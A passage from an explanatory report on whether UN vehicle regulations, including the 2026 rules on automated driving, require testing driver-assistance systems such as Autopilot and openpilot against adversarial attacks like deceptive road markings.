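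These provisions leave the choice of tests open and don't specify a number of runs. Whether they cover a marking on the road is debatable. The regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system or person. But it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a printed marking doesn't alter those components. An authority that considered such attacks a high risk could test for them, but the provisions don't require it to run a crossed experiment.

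The regulation could still help with the white-box arms. A manufacturer must give the approval authority enough information, in confidence, to carry out its checks, even if that information is a trade secret. If the manufacturer doesn't, the authority must refuse approval. It is uncertain whether the required information includes a neural network's parameters, but an approval authority is in a stronger position to ask for them than a university.

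The newer rules on automated driving also don't prescribe such an experiment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. They apply to systems that do all the driving, so they don't cover level 2 systems such as Autopilot and openpilot, the subject of most tests on real cars. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, show that their test environments are credible, and fit a system that stores safety-relevant data.

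The drafts relied more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a March session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Draft guidance listed on the site includes confirmatory testing in the compliance assessment. A manufacturer could use a crossed experiment as evidence in its safety case, and an authority could ask how the system copes with deliberate deception. In September 2026, according to another session report on the site, the UN group on cybersecurity and software updates was working on vehicles built in several stages, approval arrangements, component approvals and software identification. The report did not list a standard test for adversarial attacks.
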